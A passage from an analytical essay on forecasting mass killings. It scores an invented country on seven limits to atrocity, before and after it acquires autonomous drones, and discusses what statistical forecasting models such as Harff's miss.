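Neither model includes weapons. That is defensible for Harff's cases, because every government in a civil war has weapons. Weapons are still relevant to repression in general. In 1999 the political scientist Shannon Blanton found that developing countries that imported more arms tended to treat their citizens worse, though governments that already planned repression may have bought more arms.

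It is too early to include an indicator for automated forces in a statistical model. A variable's weight is estimated from past cases, and there is no confirmed mass killing by fully autonomous weapons. Elastic-net regression would shrink the weight to zero, and an analyst who set it by hand would be adding an opinion to a forecast that appears to be based on data. Piloted armed drones are a better candidate. Dozens of countries have acquired them at different dates, so researchers could test whether including drones improves the forecast. The test would need to control for war, because countries at war both buy more drones and kill more civilians.

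Analysts who write country reports could already record whether an automated force answers to the army or to the ruler's own guard, whether it trains for use inside the country, how many people operate it, and who can switch it off. Those facts are relevant to whether people could refuse to take part in an atrocity, which neither model measures directly.

### Scoring a state

The table below describes an invented country whose president has just survived a disputed election. Its army is mostly conscripts, and a minority group lives in a mountainous border province. The scores are judgements of how strongly each of the seven limits holds back a campaign to destroy the minority and a massacre of protesters in the capital. They run from 0 (no obstacle) to 3 (enough to prevent the killing on its own). The second score in each pair applies after the president acquires 10,000 autonomous drones,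 run by a loyal guard of 300 people.

| Limit | Killing the minority | Killing protesters | What the scores rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent at the top | 3 → 3 | 1 → 1 | Partly guesswork: drones might tempt him |
| Weapons | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | Good evidence: the army already has rifles |
| Willing people | 1 → 0 | 3 → 1 | Past refusals for the first score, guesswork for the second |
| Organisation | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | Fair evidence from past campaigns |
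| Information on victims | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | Good evidence: cameras cannot see ethnicity, but a crowd is visible |
| Access to victims | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | Fair evidence from drone attacks in Sudan |
| Outside resistance | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Guesswork: the army might fight the drones |

The highest score in each column marks the binding constraint. For the minority, it is the president's lack of intent, which scores 3 both before and after the drone purchase, so the drones change little. Foreign governments would do best to watch for a hardline faction gaining power and to make the consequences of an atrocity clear to the president. For the protesters, the binding constraint before the purchase is the conscripts' unwillingness to shoot, which scores 3. Afterwards it is outside resistance, which scores 2, so a massacre has become easier.

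The purchase also changes which measures help the protesters. Before it, protecting soldiers who refuse to shoot helps most. Once the drones arrive, the conscripts are no longer needed to shoot, so the people to reach are the 300 guards, the foreign suppliers and the generals who might oppose the president. Blocking the sale would have helped more than any of these measures.

Adding up the scores would hide these differences. Both totals fall by two, from 9 to 7 for the minority and from 7 to 5 for the protesters, which would wrongly suggest that the drones raised the danger to both groups equally. The scores only rank obstacles, so a 2 is not twice as strong as a 1.

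The results depend heavily on the guesses. If the conscripts would fight the drones to protect the crowd, resistance in the last column should be 3, and the purchase would no longer make a massacre easier. On Valentino's strategic account, drones that made killing cheap and deniable might lower the first score from 3 to 2, and the minority would be in more danger after all. On Leader Maynard's ideological account, the first score would stay at 3.

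Harff's model and the Early Warning Project's would give this country the same risk before and after the purchase, because the purchase would change none of their variables. That would be about right for the minority but could be badly wrong for the protesters. If more than 1,000 of them died, the project might count their deaths as a mass killing.
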